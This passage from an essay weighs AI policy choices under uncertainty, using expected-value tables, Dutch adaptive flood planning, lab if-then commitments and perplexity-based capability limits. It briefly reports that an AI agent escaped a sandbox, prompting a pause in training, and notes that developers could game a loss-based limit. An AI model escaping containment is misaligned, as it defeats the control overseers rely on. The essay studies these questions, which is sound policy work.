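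The curse doesn't justify abandoning expected value either. A bettor who corrected the estimates would also choose reporting, without using maximin or any other robust rule. The curse affects robust planners too. An analyst who uses an imperfect model to score thousands of plans for robustness and picks the highest scorer should expect that plan to perform worse than its score suggests, for the same reason. Well-understood options have the advantage, and robust methods often, but not always, favour them.

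Robustness can also sacrifice little expected value when the best plan works only under precise conditions. McInerney and colleagues compare such an optimum to "dancing on the top of a needle". A plan that performs slightly worse under those conditions but works across a much wider range gives up little if the estimate is right, and loses far less than the best plan if the estimate is slightly wrong.

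In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) found a plan for the lake problem that maximised expected utility, then retested it under conditions not covered by the probabilities used to choose it. It did much worse on every objective, including economic benefits. Other plans, which an algorithm found by searching for trade-offs among several objectives, did well in the retest. This is good evidence that a plan that maximises expected utility can be fragile, though it doesn't show how likely the wider conditions are. If they are very unlikely, a town that chose one of the other plans would have given up expected utility for protection it probably won't need.

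### Measuring the price for AI policy

The low-ceiling half of the calculation is easier to estimate. Researchers could compare places and periods with different rules on access to powerful models, and record what users pay, how many new firms enter the market and how long useful products are delayed. Under New York's reporting law, companies and regulators will be able to record what compliance costs and which incidents officials learn about as a result.

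They also need to know how a policy's effects change with its strength, since this affects how much expected value a mixture gives up. Developers already differ in how long they test a model and how widely they release it at first. Comparing these practices could show whether a short delay gives defenders most of the benefit of a long one, or hardly any. It would also help to know how much sooner outsiders match a model when its developer releases it openly.

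To correct for the optimiser's curse, agencies would have to write down the expected effect of each policy before adopting it and publish the actual effect afterwards. With a few dozen of these comparisons, they could estimate how large the errors usually are and whether they are larger for restrictions than for disclosure rules. If the errors were about equal, one of the best arguments that robustness does not reduce expected value would fail.

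The benefit of restriction in a high-ceiling world is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy prevented. Researchers can still calculate how large that benefit must be for restriction to beat reporting. With the other values in the table unchanged, it must be above 50 at even odds, or above 110 if the probability of the high-ceiling world is 25 per cent. Two people who disagree about the exact benefit may still agree on whether it exceeds the threshold.

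## Fixed plans and plans that change with the evidence

The expected values calculated so far assume that a government chooses only once. Some people doubt that any single action suits both worlds but think that a plan that changes with the evidence can. An adaptive plan sets out in advance which observations will change what the government does. The government doesn't have to know the capability ceiling today, but it needs a warning that it can recognise early enough to act on.

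### How the Dutch plan for a rising sea

A signpost is something planners monitor, such as sea level, because it could show that their plan is about to stop working. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which they have agreed to act. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and three colleagues combined signposts and triggers with maps of the order in which planners could take different measures. They called the method dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

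Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop working. A hypothetical dike might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre. Climate scenarios then affect only when the dike reaches that limit. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the dike lasts a century, and if it rises 10 millimetres a year, 50 years. Next, planners list the measures that could replace the dike, and the ones that could follow those. The result looks like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where planners can change from one to another. They choose a first measure, check which later ones it would rule out, and set the triggers.

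A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for building the next measure. If a storm barrier takes 20 years to build, work has to start at 40 centimetres of sea level rise when the sea is rising at the slower rate, but at 30 centimetres when it is rising at the faster one. Planners therefore need to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it is.

The Dutch Delta Programme, which began in 2010, plans the country's flood defences and water supply in this way. It reviews its main strategies every six years and keeps later options open, for instance by reserving land beside rivers. The coast is the simplest case, because ships regularly add sand to it and can add more if the sea rises faster. The IJsselmeer, a large lake that drains into the sea, was a harder case. In 2008 a state committee advised raising the lake's level by up to 1.5 metres by the end of the century, so that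 it could keep draining as the sea rose. The programme instead chose to install pumps and postpone any large rise in the lake's level until at least 2050.

Natural variation can hide an acceleration in sea-level rise for years, so the Dutch also follow new research. After studies suggested that Antarctic ice might melt much faster than expected, the government started a research programme in 2019 instead of rebuilding its defences at once. Climate scientists increasingly take such uncertain findings into account. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2024) describes how the UN's climate panel has used methods for deep uncertainty to include low-confidence evidence that matters to policy.

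Dutch flood planners have advantages that AI policymakers lack. The sea rises over decades, tide gauges measure it in agreed units, and public bodies run the main defences.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a government starts with reporting and switches to restriction if warning signs appear. In the low-ceiling world this plan is worth 10, the same as reporting. In the high-ceiling world it is worth 70 if the warning comes in time, which is less than 100 because restriction starts late. If the warning does not come in time, it is worth 20. With p as the probability of the high-ceiling world and q as the chance of a timely warning there, the plan's expected value is:

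(1 − p) × 10 + p × (20 + 50q)

When p is 0.3, the adaptive plan is worth 13 + 15q and immediate restriction is worth 16, so the adaptive plan is better if q, the chance of a timely warning, is above 0.2. When p is 0.5, the adaptive plan is worth 15 + 25q and immediate restriction is worth 40, so the adaptive plan is worse unless a timely warning is certain, in which case the two are equal.

| Probability of the high-ceiling world | Best fixed action and its expected value | Adaptive plan, warning never in time | Adaptive plan, warning always in time | Chance of timely warning needed to beat the fixed action |
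|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Open release, 21 | 11 | 16 | Cannot beat it |
| 0.2 | Open release or reporting, 12 | 12 | 22 | Any above zero |
| 0.3 | Restriction, 16 | 13 | 28 | Above 20% |
| 0.4 | Restriction, 28 | 14 | 34 | Above 70% |
| 0.5 | Restriction, 40 | 15 | 40 | Can only match it |

The adaptive plan suits people whose estimates of p are in the middle of the range. Two officials who put p at 0.2 and 0.4 would disagree about the best fixed action, but both should prefer the adaptive plan if they think a timely warning is 80 per cent likely. People who are already fairly sure which world they are in would gain little from it.

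The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose a false alarm would lead the government to restrict access in the low-ceiling world, reducing the plan's value there from 10 to −20. When p is 0.3, a one-in-five chance of a false alarm raises the required chance of a timely warning from 20 to 48 per cent. Planners can't solve the problem just by making the trigger more sensitive, because that would catch more real dangers but would usually cause more false alarms too.

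A related calculation gives the value of information, which is how much expected value would rise if people could learn something before acting. At even odds, a government that knew the ceiling would choose open release in the low-ceiling world and restriction in the high-ceiling one, for an average of 65. The best it can do without knowing is 40, so knowing the ceiling is worth 25. Information is most valuable when people are close to changing their minds about the best action, so knowing the ceiling is worth 35 when p is 0.3 but only 16 when p is 0.1.

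Imperfect information can be worth little. Suppose the odds are even and a study identifies the correct world four times in five. If it indicates a high ceiling, restriction is worth 76. If it indicates a low one, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the ceiling is high, and the best action is worth only 12. The average is 44, just 4 more than without the study. A study that was right nine times in ten would add 14.5, but one that was right less than about 73 per cent of the time would add nothing, because the government would restrict access whatever the result. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want governments to pay for research that reduces uncertainty, but the research has to be accurate enough to change a decision.

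### If-then commitments and RAND's triggers

AI developers already have plans of this kind. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk ratings, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or hold the model back. The policies also name the people who decide and the documents they need.

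Some triggers loosen a rule instead of tightening it. The same paper notes that under a proposal by Anthropic, a developer may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. This stops a careful company from falling behind for no benefit, but it also lets one careless company weaken the others' plans.

Events in 2026 tested these commitments. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether models meet such thresholds. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a computing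 environment meant to isolate it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that a developer can stop when something alarming happens, but a good trigger would lead it to stop before an agent escaped.

In the 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and the other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would prompt officials to revise plans that assume transformative AI is a long way off, but no policy would take effect automatically.

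Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such triggers as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, but policy "did not change dramatically" after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to organise regular reassessments, without promising a particular response.

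That caution may be realistic, but it removes much of an adaptive plan's value. In the worked example, q is the chance that a warning appears and the government acts on it in time. If a warning appears in nine cases out of ten but officials act on only one warning in ten, q is 0.09. At that value of q, and with p at 0.3, the adaptive plan is worse than immediate restriction.

OpenAI's latest figures give some idea of how close RAND's triggers are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents now complete, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The share was 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

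The 46 per cent figure is the success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over to AI. RAND's threshold of half applies to a different measure, the share of all AI research that AI performs. The tasks are also much shorter than projects lasting several weeks, since even a two-week project takes about 80 hours, at least 20 times as long as each task.

Another measure suggests that AI can manage much longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an evaluation organisation, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. The two results come from different models and different tasks, so both can be correct. A trigger based on project length would have to specify the test and the required success rate. Otherwise, a company and a regulator could each cite the result that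 suited it.

RAND's triggers also measure what AI can do, while the main dispute at the end of 2026 is about its effects. AI could do most AI research even in a low-ceiling world, and a government that restricted access when AI crossed either threshold would then be responding to a false alarm. One of RAND's other indicators, economic value, does measure effects, using productivity statistics and how far firms have moved beyond pilot projects. But a rise in national productivity might come too late to serve as a warning.

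Better signposts would be tasks on which the two camps make different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor named two such tasks, geopolitical forecasting and persuasion. They would have reason to revise their view before any catastrophe if AI clearly outperformed trained people at both. A government could agree on the tests with both camps now, before either knows the results.

### A limit that might never bind

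In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not specify where it should lie, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

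The proposed restriction would take effect only if AI came near a set limit. It should therefore do almost no harm if the ceiling on AI capabilities is low, and could do a great deal of good if the ceiling is high. Bostrom's windfall clause has the same advantage. The proposed restriction also would not require anyone to find the ceiling first, because developers could pass each threshold by improving their safeguards.

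Whether the limit would really stay dormant in a low-ceiling world depends on how developers measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, is:

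loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) discusses a proposal under which developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A lower loss means better predictions. If he is using natural logarithms, a model's predictions of the next token at that level are on average about as uncertain as predictions of a coin toss.

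A model's ability to predict text could become very high even in a low-ceiling world. This limit, like the one in Plan A, would then delay useful models for no benefit, perhaps for years if better monitoring proved difficult. The proposal takes effect only if AI's ability rises far enough, which could happen in either world. It would be less likely than long-term licensing to do harm in the low-ceiling world, but its design would not rule out harm.

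Davidmanheim also points out that developers' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. The one that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 170 scores 0.76 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if all developers used the same test passages.

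Other problems are harder to fix. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss over time and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that the loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. He adds that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. AI could then become more dangerous while its score stayed within the limit. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan's objections are good reasons to agree on those before setting a limit.

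### When the switch might fail

A fast takeoff could leave no time to change course. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can complete projects that take a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year, and that the length of the projects it can complete doubles every four months. If a restriction takes two years to negotiate and enforce, governments have to start six doublings before the danger begins, when AI can manage only about 31 hours of work. If they wait until it can manage 80 hours, they have about 19 months left. They would have even less time if AI were speeding up its own development.

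Sarma and colleagues accept that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Their own report shows how quickly such assessments go out of date. Early in 2026 they reported that AI was well below expert level on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. That November, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

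Defenders of adaptive plans can reply that governments should respond faster as well as look for earlier warnings. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends drawing up contingency plans so that American officials can act faster. One plan would require information-sharing and tests for dangerous capabilities if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. In the illustration, cutting the response time from two years to six months would let governments wait until AI could manage tasks of about 700 hours.

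This does not help if AI goes from manageable to uncontrollable within weeks. Anyone who thinks that likely could reverse the plan, restricting access now and relaxing the rules if the ceiling proves low. Suppose relaxing them in time would raise the value of restriction in the low-ceiling world from −20 to 5. At even odds, the reversed plan is worth 40 plus 12.5 times the chance of relaxing in time, so it is better than permanent restriction if there is any such chance. Relaxing in time would be hard, because there is no date by which the ceiling becomes clear, and companies that hold licences would have a reason to defend the rules.

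Some steps also can't be undone. Nobody can recall an openly released model, so an adaptive plan should leave open release until late, even if a low ceiling seems likely. Suppose p, the probability of a high ceiling, is 0.1. Suppose also that waiting would reduce the benefit of open release in the low-ceiling world from 30 to 20, but would reveal the ceiling in time for the government to impose a restriction worth 70 if it were high. The expected value of waiting would be 25, compared with 21 for releasing immediately. This advantage disappears if waiting reveals little, as it might for a long time.

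Restrictions can have permanent effects too. Lifting a licensing rule wouldn't create the firms it had kept from starting, and officials might keep the surveillance powers they gained to enforce it. A short delay that ends automatically unless legislators renew it is easier to reverse than a licensing system with its own agency.

Even with a good trigger, the parties may dispute whether AI has crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be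 interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Uncertainty about a threshold can also undermine cooperation. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies asked to stop at a vaguely defined limit might fail to cooperate for the same reason.

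One remedy is to decide in advance who will judge and who has to prove what. If a rule applies whenever a developer can't rule out a capability, as OpenAI could not in August, there is no need to wait for proof, though there will be more false alarms. Giving outsiders access would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could settle many factual disputes, but if the evidence stays secret, everyone else has to trust their conclusions.

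A plan to change course is useless if nobody can carry it out. People working on nuclear safety and pandemics learned to coordinate over decades, often after accidents. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that for AI, arrangements for coordinating have to exist before the first serious incident. It proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their if-then plans, perhaps with a bond they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger was met. Companies have reasons to resist, because published triggers limit their freedom to act and a badly set trigger can damage their credibility.

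The need for preparation strengthens the case for policies that are good in every scenario. Incident reporting and government expertise do only modest good by themselves, but they can make a timely switch more likely. In the worked example, when p is 0.4 and the chance of a timely warning is 50 per cent, the adaptive plan is worth 24 and immediate restriction 28. Raising that chance to 80 per cent increases the adaptive plan's value to 30, which makes it the better choice. This improvement is worth 6 to a government that would otherwise follow the adaptive plan, but only 2 to one that would otherwise restrict access immediately.
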